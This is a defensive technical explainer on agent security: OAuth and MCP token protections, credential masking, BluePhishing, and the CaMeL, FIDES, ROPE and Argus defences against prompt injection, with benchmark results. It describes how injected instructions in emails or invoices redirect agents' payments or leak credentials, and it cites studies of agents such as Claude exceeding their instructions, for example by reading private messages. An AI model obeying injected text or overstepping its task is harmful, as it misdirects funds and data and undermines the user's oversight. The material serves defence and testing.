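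### How OAuth delegates access

The simplest way to give an agent access to a service is to give it the user's password. The agent can then do everything the user can, and the user can withdraw its access only by changing the password. OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, replaces the password with a token issued to one program for a stated purpose.

Suppose a company's accounts agent needs to read invoices at `api.supplier.example`. In OAuth, the agent's software is the client and the invoice service is the resource server. The authorization server, which the supplier or another company may run, signs users in and issues tokens.

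1. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and states which permission it wants, here reading invoices.
2. The user signs in on that page and approves the request. The agent never sees the password.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time value called an authorization code.
4. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server and receives an access token.
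5. The client attaches the token to each request for an invoice, and the invoice service checks it before replying.

Someone who intercepted the code in step 3 could try to exchange it before the client does. An addition called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) prevents this. The client generates a random secret, sends only a hash of it in step 1, and reveals the secret in step 4. A thief who has the code but not the secret can't exchange it.

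Some authorization servers also issue a refresh token, which lets the client obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. An agent that runs without a user present can use an OAuth variant in which it identifies itself with its own client secret. That secret usually lasts until someone changes it, so losing it is worse than losing an access token.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that OAuth records the user's consent only once. The agent may then make hundreds of requests, some of which the user did not foresee. A valid token shows that the user granted access, but not that the user wanted a particular action. An agent following an injected instruction still holds the same valid token.

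### What a thief can do with a token

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Four limits reduce the damage if one reaches the wrong host.

A token's scope is the list of actions it permits. A token for reading invoices cannot change the supplier's bank details. But the service decides how finely to divide its scopes, so an agent that needs one invoice may have to accept access to all of them. Scopes can also grow during a task. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client that needs another permission should request it together with all those it requested before. A long-running agent can therefore end up with a broad token after a series of reasonable requests. Starting each task with a new, narrow token avoids this.

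A short lifetime limits how long a stolen access token works, but it does little against an automated attack, which can use the token within seconds. It doesn't help at all if the attacker also steals the refresh token.

Naming a token's audience, the service it is meant for, restricts where the token works. RFC 8707, an internet standard, defines a `resource` parameter that the client uses to name the service it wants to use. The authorization server writes that name into the token, and other services should reject the token. Without this limit, a malicious service could take a token it received from a client and try it at another service that trusts the same authorization server. Dissanayaka calls this audience confusion and considers it the most common exploit in production, though the article gives no figures.

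Binding a token to a key prevents a host that receives the token from reusing it at the supplier, which restricting the token's audience does not. One method is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which became an internet standard in 2023. The client creates a pair of cryptographic keys, and the authorization server records the public key in the token. With each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the request's address and the time. The supplier would reject a statement sent to another host because it contains the wrong address, and that host lacks the private key to sign a new one.

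The table separates two kinds of theft, because the audience helps with only one of them.

| Limit | A stranger's host receives the supplier's token | A malicious service reuses a token meant for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The stranger can read invoices but not change anything | The service can take only the actions the token lists |
| Short life | The token works at the supplier until it expires | The token works elsewhere until it expires |
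| Named audience | The token still works at the supplier | Other services refuse it |
| Bound to a key | The supplier refuses it | Other services refuse it |

Each limit works only if the receiving service checks it. Key binding also does not help when an attacker controls the agent, because an agent that has accepted an injected instruction will sign the attacker's requests with its own key. In the Model Context Protocol's main specification, clients send bearer tokens, so an operator who wants key binding needs to check whether both the client and the service support it.

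### Passkeys and the sign-in page

These limits don't protect the user's password in step 2, where a lookalike page could collect it. A passkey removes that risk. When the user registers one, the device creates a pair of keys for that site, keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, the browser adds the origin of the page it is showing, and the device signs the result.

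The browser lets a page use only the passkeys registered for its own domain. If a user reaches `supplier-billing.example` by mistake, the browser finds no passkey for that domain and has nothing to send, even if the page looks genuine. The signed data also includes the page's origin, and the genuine site rejects a signature made for any other origin. A one-time code from a text message has neither protection, since the user can type it into any page.

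Passkeys normally require a person to unlock the device, so they suit the sign-in that authorises an agent better than the agent's own unattended requests. They do not protect the token issued after sign-in. If a site still accepts passwords or resets accounts by email, attackers can use those routes instead.

*Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) reports real attacks that began with passkey-themed lures. The attackers kept their access through the account's multi-factor sign-in settings, then read email and files in Microsoft's cloud. The domain check cannot stop an attacker from persuading someone to change those settings.

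### How an MCP client finds the right sign-in service

A developer can record the address of a familiar supplier's authorization server in advance. But an agent that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) may connect to a tool server for the first time mid-task, and then has to get that address from the tool server itself. The current revision of the MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, sets out how a client should check the information it receives. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, describes the revision's changes as established OAuth practice, made more explicit for clients that deal with many servers and organisations.

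The client first calls the tool server without a token. The server rejects the request and returns a link to a document that lists the authorization servers it uses. The client picks one and fetches that server's description, which gives the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens.

The description also contains an issuer, which is the authorization server's identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the issuer to be identical to the identifier the client used to find the description. If a client fetches a description from `attacker.example` and it names `honest.example` as the issuer, the client must discard the description. The client must also keep separate credentials for each authorization server.

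The client then records the issuer and opens the sign-in page, using PKCE and the `resource` parameter. If the reply contains an issuer, the client must compare it with the recorded one before sending the authorization code anywhere. This check counters mix-up attacks, in which a malicious authorization server tries to obtain a code or token that a legitimate one issued.

The specification only recommends that authorization servers include the issuer, so the comparison does not fully prevent mix-up attacks, although Dissanayaka writes that it "slams the door" on them. If a server omits the issuer and has never advertised that it supplies one, the client proceeds without the comparison. A later revision is expected to make inclusion compulsory.

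Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a tool server to reject any token that was not issued for it, and forbids passing tokens through. For example, if a tool server for company files has to call a separate storage service, it must get its own token from the storage service's authorization server instead of forwarding the agent's. Otherwise every server along the way could replay a token it was only supposed to check, and the storage service could not tell whose authority it was acting on. This is the same confused deputy problem that Hardy described in a compiler.

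These rules have two large gaps. The first is that authorisation is optional in MCP, so a product can support the protocol without implementing them, and tool servers that run as local programs should instead take their credentials from the computer's environment. The second is that the checks establish only that the documents and replies agree with each other. A malicious tool server can have a consistent sign-in service of its own, so someone still has to decide whether the agent should connect to that server at all.

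### A flaw in the official Python kit, and false tool servers

Software can fail to implement the protections in a specification. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a security advisory for the SDK, which many developers use to build MCP clients in Python. The SDK accepted the sign-in service's location from the tool server without always checking it. A malicious tool server could therefore make a client send its client secret, authorization code and PKCE secret to an attacker-controlled host.

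PKCE did not help, because the client handed over both the code and the secret meant to protect it. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, says that when a person had to approve the sign-in, they saw the genuine page. It showed in a test that the stolen values could yield a valid token with all the application's permissions. Its report describes no attacks on real users.

The maintainers rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 for clients that run without a person and 6.5 for those that need one. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released on 7 September, make the client work out which sign-in service it expects before it fetches any details, and refuse any other. The specification had included the rule about matching issuers since July.

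After upgrading, developers of clients that run unattended also have to name the sign-in service the credentials belong to. Until they do, the client still goes wherever the tool server sends it. Version 1.30.0 includes a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Developers should also clear stored client registrations once. If a client may have connected to an untrusted server, they should replace its secret and cancel its tokens. I would name the sign-in service first, because an automatic update doesn't do it.

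The same kit had a related weakness. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package*, a list of known flaws, affected versions followed redirects from the tool server to any other host and forwarded custom headers, where some developers put an API key (a long-lived credential for a program). A key meant for one host could therefore reach another without the model making any mistake.

Some fake tool servers attack without a sign-in step. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reported malicious servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, before the agent had called any tool, they launched programs that steal data and tamper with the clipboard. OAuth doesn't protect against this, because the user has installed the attacker's program on their own computer. Users should check the publisher before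 installing a tool server and run new ones in a virtual machine that holds no credentials.

### Keeping the secret out of the sandbox

An agent cannot leak a credential it does not have. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude could send out cloud credentials only because it could read them. A proxy can keep the real credential outside the sandbox and add it to requests as they leave.

Anthropic calls this masking in Claude Code. Commands in the sandbox receive a meaningless placeholder that changes each session. When a command makes a request, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value, but only for hosts the operator has approved in that credential's `injectHosts` setting.

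Suppose the accounts agent has a masked token for the supplier, approved only for `api.supplier.example`. To fetch an invoice, the agent's program puts the placeholder in its request and sends the request to the proxy. The proxy finds the host on the list of permitted destinations and decrypts the request. It swaps the placeholder for the real token and forwards the request over a new encrypted connection. The supplier checks the token's scope, expiry and audience and returns the invoice. The model, the program and the program's log never contain the real token.

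Suppose an injected instruction sends the same request to `supplier-billing.example`, a lookalike domain. The proxy blocks the connection because the host is not on the list. If an administrator had added the lookalike by mistake, the proxy would connect but leave the placeholder unchanged, and the attacker would receive a string that no service accepts.

The second protection does not apply if the operator leaves `injectHosts` empty, because the proxy then adds the credential for every permitted host. The lookalike would receive the real token, and only the token's limits would restrict what whoever runs the lookalike could do with it.

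The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the swap, which reduces privacy. If an operator forgets to turn decryption on, the placeholder reaches the supplier unchanged and the sign-in fails, which is inconvenient but safe. The default for masking part of a file is riskier. The operator writes a pattern that identifies the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code normally lets commands read the whole file unmasked. A file that should contain a secret therefore needs the stricter `deny` option. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files instead of substituting a placeholder, so tools that sign in with those files stop working.

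Operators also have to list each credential themselves, because Claude Code has no built-in list of files to protect. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. Masking covers only commands in the sandbox, so a local tool server, which runs outside it, can still read the original credentials.

Giving the agent a placeholder instead of the real token does not stop it from misusing the right host. If the agent follows an injected instruction to delete records at the supplier, the proxy will add the real token to that request too, so only a narrow token scope can prevent the deletion.

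### BluePhishing: false agents that ask for approval

Attackers can use a false service to obtain an agent's credentials, but they can also create a false agent that asks a company for credentials of its own. *BluePhishing* (November 2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes how the second attack could happen in Microsoft Entra, which many companies use to manage sign-ins. Entra now gives AI agents their own identities, and Proofpoint observes that the design closely follows the one for ordinary applications and inherits many of the same opportunities for abuse.

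Microsoft Entra creates agents from a template called a blueprint, which sets their permissions. A company can approve a blueprint that someone else published. Antipov (2026) explains in *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* that an attacker can publish a blueprint and send a victim a link to Microsoft's genuine approval page. If the victim agrees, the attacker can create up to 250 agent identities in the company's cloud without stealing a password. An administrator's approval can cover the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can grant only their own access.

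The page is real, so checking its address finds nothing wrong, and a passkey works normally. The victim's mistake is trusting the publisher. Approval also grants more than it appears to. Entra automatically lets the blueprint create agents, and an administrator cannot withdraw that permission separately. In Proofpoint's tests, some permissions that new agents inherited did not appear in Entra's displays, so even a careful reviewer could have missed them.

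BluePhishing has been demonstrated, but Antipov reports no evidence that anyone has used it in a real attack. Proofpoint told Microsoft about it before publishing. Attackers do use an older, related technique, and Proofpoint has seen email campaigns that impersonated more than 50 ordinary applications. In 2025, Microsoft responded to the wider problem by requiring administrators to approve third-party applications by default.

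Proofpoint advises companies to restrict who can approve outside blueprints, check the permissions each one requests and watch the logs for new agents. The advice became more pressing in November, when Microsoft planned to let ordinary Entra users create blueprints by default.

A blueprint can put customers at risk even if its publisher is honest. Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026) notes that a blueprint's publisher manages its credentials, so customers cannot protect them. Datadog warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach every agent made from it, in every company that uses it. A company that approves an outside blueprint therefore relies on the publisher's security for as long as the approval lasts.

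### Signed descriptions and signed requests

Several proposals would let an agent prove its identity cryptographically. MCP already identifies clients in a simple way, without signatures. A client can use a web address as its identifier, and the authorization server reads a description of the client at that address. Dissanayaka stresses that this identifies the client's software but doesn't authenticate a particular running agent, and that the authorization server still has to decide whether to trust the client.

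In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced in 2025 for communication between agents, each agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to authenticate. Version 0.3, released in July 2025, added optional signatures for these cards. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the listed skills are real or that the agent is safe. An attacker can sign a card for a lookalike agent with their own key, so anyone checking a signature still needs a trustworthy record of who owns each key.

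With Web Bot Auth, an agent signs each web request it sends. The agent's operator publishes its public keys on its own domain, and each signature covers the name of the host being contacted and an expiry time. A website can then distinguish an agent such as OpenAI's from a program that copies its name. OpenAI began signing ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025. The method builds on RFC 9421, a finished standard for signing web messages, but the rules for agents were still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force in early 2026.

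A shop can use the signature on a request to identify the company that operates the agent. The signature does not show whether the user wanted the purchase, because an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction signs its requests in the same way. It also does not protect the agent from a fake shop, since it identifies only the caller.

In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on how companies can apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to software and AI agents. The centre asked for comments on identifying agents, limiting their authority, recording their actions and reducing prompt injection. The paper sets no requirements, so citing it does not show that a vendor has met a standard.

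Operators can give each agent a separate account and a token limited to the permissions it needs. If the accounting agent and the sales assistant share one login, the supplier's records cannot show which of them requested an invoice, and cancelling the login stops both. With separate accounts, staff can trace a suspicious request to one agent and disable only that agent's access.

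## Setting rules for what untrusted text may influence

A narrow token can stop the accounts agent from deleting the supplier's records, but it can't stop a payment to the wrong bank account if paying invoices is the agent's job. The host, credential and tool are all correct, but a stranger chose the account number. To catch this, software outside the model has to record where each piece of data came from and limit what untrusted data may influence.

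### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow control is an old computer security method that labels data and blocks actions that would break rules about those labels. An integrity label records whether outsiders could have written the data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. If an outsider could have written either document, the summary is untrusted.

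*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two rules that software can check before each tool call. The integrity rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the choice of tool and all its arguments (the details passed to it) depend on trusted data alone. The confidentiality rule allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the data. This second rule limits what a successful injection can leak, but does not prevent the injection.

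These rules are hard to apply to a language model because any text in its context can influence anything it writes. The safe assumption is that the model's output is only as trustworthy as the least trusted text it has read. Under this assumption, an agent that has read one stranger's email can no longer take consequential actions. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tested a GPT-4o agent this way on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. With no attack under way, the rules cut the share of tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack.

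### CaMeL: planning before reading

An agent can keep more of its abilities if the model that chooses its actions never receives untrusted text. In the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed, a planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tools, while a quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results under names, and the planning model can pass a result to a tool by name without receiving its contents.

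CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, develops this idea. The planner turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads anything from outside. A custom interpreter then runs the program and records the source and permitted readers of every value. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the operator's policy. An injected instruction cannot add a step because the program is already written. The checks also keep a value from an untrusted source out of any tool whose policy forbids it. Some actions require the user's confirmation.

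According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. The design assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which may be false if the user has pasted in a stranger's text. Its designers also demonstrated two side channels through which an observer could learn private information from the program's behaviour. CaMeL does not try to stop injections that only make a summary misleading.

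Planning in advance fails when the right steps depend on what the agent reads. For example, nobody can write the program for "do what John's email asks" before reading the email. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, contains many tasks that require the agent to change its plan as it works. CaMeL completed none of them in tests reported in *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

### FIDES: hiding text and revealing one answer

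Costa and colleagues built FIDES, which lets the planner choose its steps as it goes and hides only data that would make the planner's context less trusted. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to a calendar.

1. The planner calls the email tool. The software labels the emails as untrusted, stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
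2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request. The software accepts only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. The planner reads the answer. It depends on untrusted text, but one word from a fixed pair is very unlikely to carry an instruction, so the policy can allow it to influence the next step.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
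5. The planner passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing the contents, and the software checks the labels before the tool runs.

An attacker can still cause a false answer or a false meeting, but can't turn the calendar task into a payment.

FIDES guarantees that secret data does not flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it, but an observer could still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls. The guarantee assumes that the labels are correct and that the user's messages, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

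On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. With the rules off, 21 succeeded, so hiding text did not stop every injection without the final check. Averaged over the four task groups, GPT-4o completed about 84% of tasks with no defence and 50% with FIDES, compared with 42% for the simpler agent under the same rules. OpenAI's o1, a better model, recovered some of the loss, completing 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES compared with GPT-4o's 41%.

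The result of zero depends on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but the developer of a real product has no list of attacks to work from. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can silently remove the protection.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A developer can apply Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) without building a labelling system. It says that an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

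- it processes untrustworthy input (A);
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems (B);
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world (C).

If an agent needs all three properties, a person must approve its actions or the developer must add another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but property C also covers harmful changes, such as the unwanted resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration.

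Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the inbox. The developer can let the assistant read email only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or let it send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent's properties can also change during a session. It might browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

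Meta published no test results. The rule is also coarse, because it treats every action in a session the same way. The accounts agent reads invoices from outside, has access to the company's money and makes payments, so a person would have to approve every payment, including routine ones to accounts the company has used for years.

### ROPE: a rule for each argument

Ma and colleagues published a finer-grained design in August 2026. Before deployment, the operator lists every tool that can change something or send data out, and every argument an attacker could use to do harm, such as a payment's recipient. Each argument gets a default rule about where its value may come from.

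When a request arrives, a model called the router adjusts these rules to the task. It sees the request, the user's account facts and the list, but nothing from outside. As the agent works, ordinary software records the origin of each text it reads. Three origins can count as trusted:

- the user's request and verified identity;
- an authenticated source that the request names, such as a particular sender;
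- the user's own protected records, such as a log of past payments.

Before a listed tool runs, the software checks that each value covered by an origin rule appears in full in a text the rule allows. The check doesn't use a model, and the agent can still change its plan.

Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write never reaches an argument that has an origin rule, however the attacker words the text. The proof assumes that the platform identifies sources correctly, that attackers' text stays out of the protected records, and that the list of harmful arguments is complete. It doesn't cover whether a value suits the task, so an injected instruction could still make the agent pay the wrong one of two suppliers on record.

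On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. Without an attack, the agent completed 46.7% of tasks undefended, 36.7% with ROPE, and 18.3% with DRIFT, which uses a model to judge departures from an expected plan.

Across all the standard tests, 51 attacks got past ROPE. In 23, the agent merely recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply. In 21, the agent sent harmful content, such as a phishing link, to a permitted recipient. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive choice entirely to outside text.

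The router also has to be a capable model. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, and when they substituted Gemini 3 Flash, attack success rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default reduced attack success to zero with every router, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks.

### An invoice with a new payment address

Suppose an employee tells the accounts agent to pay today's invoice from a supplier. The invoice arrives as an email attachment and names a bank account the company has never paid. The table shows what happens to the account number at each step in an agent built like FIDES.

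| Step | Label or decision |
|---|---|
| The member of staff asks the agent to pay the invoice | The request is trusted |
| The agent opens the invoice | The text is untrusted, so the planner sees only a variable name |
| The quarantined model extracts the amount and account number | Both inherit the untrusted label |
| The planner proposes a payment using both values | The choice of tool is trusted, but the two values are not |
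| The software checks the payment against the policy | It refuses, because the recipient's account must come from trusted data |

The amount also comes from the invoice, so it would fail the strict integrity rule. An operator could write a looser rule for it, such as accepting the amount if it matches the purchase order. The recipient field needs the strict rule because it determines who gets the money.

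ROPE would search the request and the company's payment records for the new account number, and refuse the payment when it didn't find it. The agent could still pay the account on record. In one test by Ma and colleagues, an agent tried to pay a genuine electricity bill, and ROPE refused because the account number appeared only in the bill. A rule about origin can't distinguish a supplier that has changed banks from a thief, so a refusal should go to someone who can phone the supplier on a known number and update the record. The agent can then try again.

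The wording of the request can weaken the rule. If the staff member asks to use the bank details in the supplier's email, ROPE may accept details from an email whose sender the platform has authenticated. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox would pass this check. For payments, the operator should therefore accept bank details only from the company's records and prevent the router from loosening that default.

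### Argus: rules enforced by the operating system

CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE check tool calls, but a single call can start a program that opens many files and connections. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, November 2026) describes Argus, which enforces rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Every program needs the kernel to open a file or contact a host. Argus can attach to an existing agent without changes to its code.

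Argus captures the user's request, and a model lists the files and hosts it names, along with what the user wants done with each. Software then discards anything on that list that does not appear in the user's own words. A request to summarise a report therefore permits reading the file but not deleting it. If a program then tries to send data, change a file outside the working folder or delete an existing file, the kernel pauses it until Argus has checked the action. Argus also tracks which programs have read sensitive files, such as cloud credentials, and limits where they can send data. If Argus refuses an action, it stops only the program responsible, so the agent can look for another way to finish the task.

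Users rarely name everything a task needs. An administrator can permit common hosts and folders in advance, but a second language model has to judge the remaining cases. Argus guarantees that a paused action won't proceed without authorisation, but the second model can authorise the wrong action.

Kashyap and colleagues ran 126 attack scenarios with real commands, and counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of five runs.

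| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% |

The completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. Argus did best against attacks that ran unusual commands. It did worst against attacks that used ordinary file reads, searches or web requests, stopping only 20% to 47% of them on every model except Opus. It also raised alerts in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2.

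With GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and completed 77.0% of tasks, while Argus stopped 61.1% and completed 98.2%. The comparison understates how well both designs handle indirect injection, because some scenarios put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which both treat as trusted.

Argus would probably allow the payment to the new account, because the agent would contact the usual payment service and the connection would look the same to the kernel whichever account the payment named. Kashyap and colleagues' guarantee excludes attacks that use only authorised operations. Argus runs only on Linux and follows only programs the agent starts on the same computer, so it suits coding agents better than agents that work through online services.

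### Which rules held against adaptive attacks

Most of these results come from attacks written before the defence existed, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Narisetty and colleagues note that adaptive attacks had already broken twelve published defences that rely on the model or on filtering its input, most of them more than 90% of the time. In June 2026 they examined whether rules enforced outside the model would do better.

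The researchers tested only one such defence, Progent, in which a model writes rules for the task and software uses them to allow or refuse each tool call. On part of AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The rate was 2.6% under one hand-written adaptive attack, but the researchers suspect this was lower because the adaptive version may have been less persuasive to the agent. Task completion under attack fell from 45% with no defence to about 26% with Progent, which also needed about 15 times as many model calls.

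Ma and colleagues made a broader comparison in August, using three models on AgentDyn and software that repeatedly revised each attack against the defence it faced.

| Defence | How it decides | Attack success when attacks adapted |
|---|---|---|
| ROPE | Software compares each value with trusted texts | Almost unchanged |
| PFI | Software hides untrusted content from the planner | Mostly low, but above 10% with Qwen3-235B |
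| Progent | Software applies rules that a model writes and updates | Above 12% with two of the three models |
| MELON | It flags tool calls that recur when the agent runs again with the task hidden | Rose with every model, for example from 2.6% to 4.6% with Qwen3-235B |
| DRIFT | A model judges departures from a plan | Rose from 3.2% to 7.4% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 7.1% to 28.5% with Qwen3-235B |

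Defences based on where data came from generally resisted attacks better than those that judge the agent's behaviour, probably because an attacker can sway a model's judgement by rewording text but cannot change where an account number came from. However, Ma and colleagues designed ROPE themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Neither team tested CaMeL or FIDES against an adaptive attack.

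Argus did poorly in a very small adaptive test. Three of six attacks succeeded with each model except Opus 4.7, which was no better than without Argus.

### The objection that strict rules make agents less useful

People use agents because agents can read something unexpected and act on it, but strict rules often prevent this. The table shows how much usefulness each design loses. The rows come from different tests and models, so they do not rank the designs.

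| Design | Test | Tasks completed without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% |
| Progent | Part of AgentDojo under attack, Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 27% |
| ROPE | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 47% | 37% |
| Argus | Shell tasks, GPT-5.1 | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Costa and colleagues reply that most of the tasks FIDES failed were ones it was meant to block. Many banking tasks told the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker would want. Most of the remaining failures happened because the model mishandled variables, which should become rarer as models improve.

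Ma and colleagues attribute much of the drop in task completion to rules that ignore the request. When they replaced ROPE's router with a rule that every value must come from the request itself, completion fell from 36.7% to 18.3%. In their tests without attacks, 215 tasks failed, but ROPE had refused something in only 96 of them. Most of the others also failed when no defence was used. Kashyap and colleagues reduce the drop by stopping one program and letting the agent continue.

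These replies don't help with tasks in which untrusted text has to determine a consequential action, such as paying the account named in a bill. Such tasks made up 83 of the 96 in which ROPE refused something. Narisetty and colleagues call them the deepest open problem in the field. The usual answer is to ask a person, which works only if the person notices when something is wrong.

### What an approval prompt has to show

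For the invoice, a useful confirmation prompt would say that the agent is about to pay £1,840 to an account ending in 5086, that the supplier's account on record ends in 2214, and that the new number comes only from an email attachment. It should also say that the bank may be unable to reverse the payment. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether an action is recoverable.

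The software should fill in the prompt from the tool call and the labels, because an injected instruction may have shaped any explanation the model writes. For a similar reason, Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from the model that reviews Claude Code's actions (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most current approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line, and that a bare question such as "Allow this action?" leaves people guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear.

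### How often people catch a dangerous action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is strong evidence of approval fatigue.

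The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also explaining why it had replaced most prompts with automated review, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither point easily explains such a large gap.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so users may think more carefully when approving a whole plan than when approving each step. But a plan approved before the agent opens an invoice does not cover a new account number in it, so that payment still needs its own check.

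In one study, writing rules in advance did not help people stop an AI agent from overstepping its task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of the excess actions, while people who had first set a rule for each type of action blocked only 40%. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". The rule-writers chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions they were asked about. The study did not involve prompt injection, but a person who approves an unnecessary purchase may well approve one an attacker has suggested.

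Automated review can also fail. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. The reviewer, like Chrome's action checker, does not receive the untrusted text. Anthropic recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

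*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible order of checks. Software first refuses anything on a list of forbidden actions, then permits anything on a list of low-risk ones, and refers the rest to a person. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. An accounts agent might have these rules.

| Action | Rule |
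|---|---|
| Read an invoice or draft a reply | Allow |
| Pay an account on record an amount that matches the purchase order | Allow, up to a daily limit |
| Pay an account on record an amount that does not match | Ask, showing both amounts |
| Pay an account that is not on record | Refuse, and send the case to someone who can phone the supplier |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Refuse, because only staff may edit that record |
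| Send payment records to an outside address | Refuse |

Only one row produces an approval prompt, and the person who sees it has two numbers to compare. The new account is refused because nobody can tell from a prompt whether a supplier has really changed banks. If the prompt about amounts appears many times a day, the operator should fix the purchase orders or set a small tolerance before staff get used to clicking "yes".

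## Testing the defences and watching them in use

Rules can look sound and still have a gap, such as a tool whose traffic bypasses the proxy. A team can find some of these gaps by attacking its own agent before anyone else does. The team also has to watch the agent in normal use, because people will try attacks the team never thought of.

### Setting up a safe test

Tests should run on an isolated copy of the agent, with the same model, tools, instructions and network rules as the real one but no real accounts or data. The team replaces secrets with markers, which are harmless invented values that occur nowhere else, such as a fictional customer's name or a key that grants no access. If a marker turns up outside the copy, it must have leaked during the test.

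The team also needs its own host to stand in for the attacker's server. Using someone else's would send them traffic they never agreed to, and the team could not read that server's logs. To test the accounts agent, the team could add an instruction to an invented invoice and see whether any payment records reach the test host. In the first round, the team leaves the host off the list of permitted destinations to test the proxy. In the second, it adds the host to the list to learn how much an attacker could take through a permitted service.

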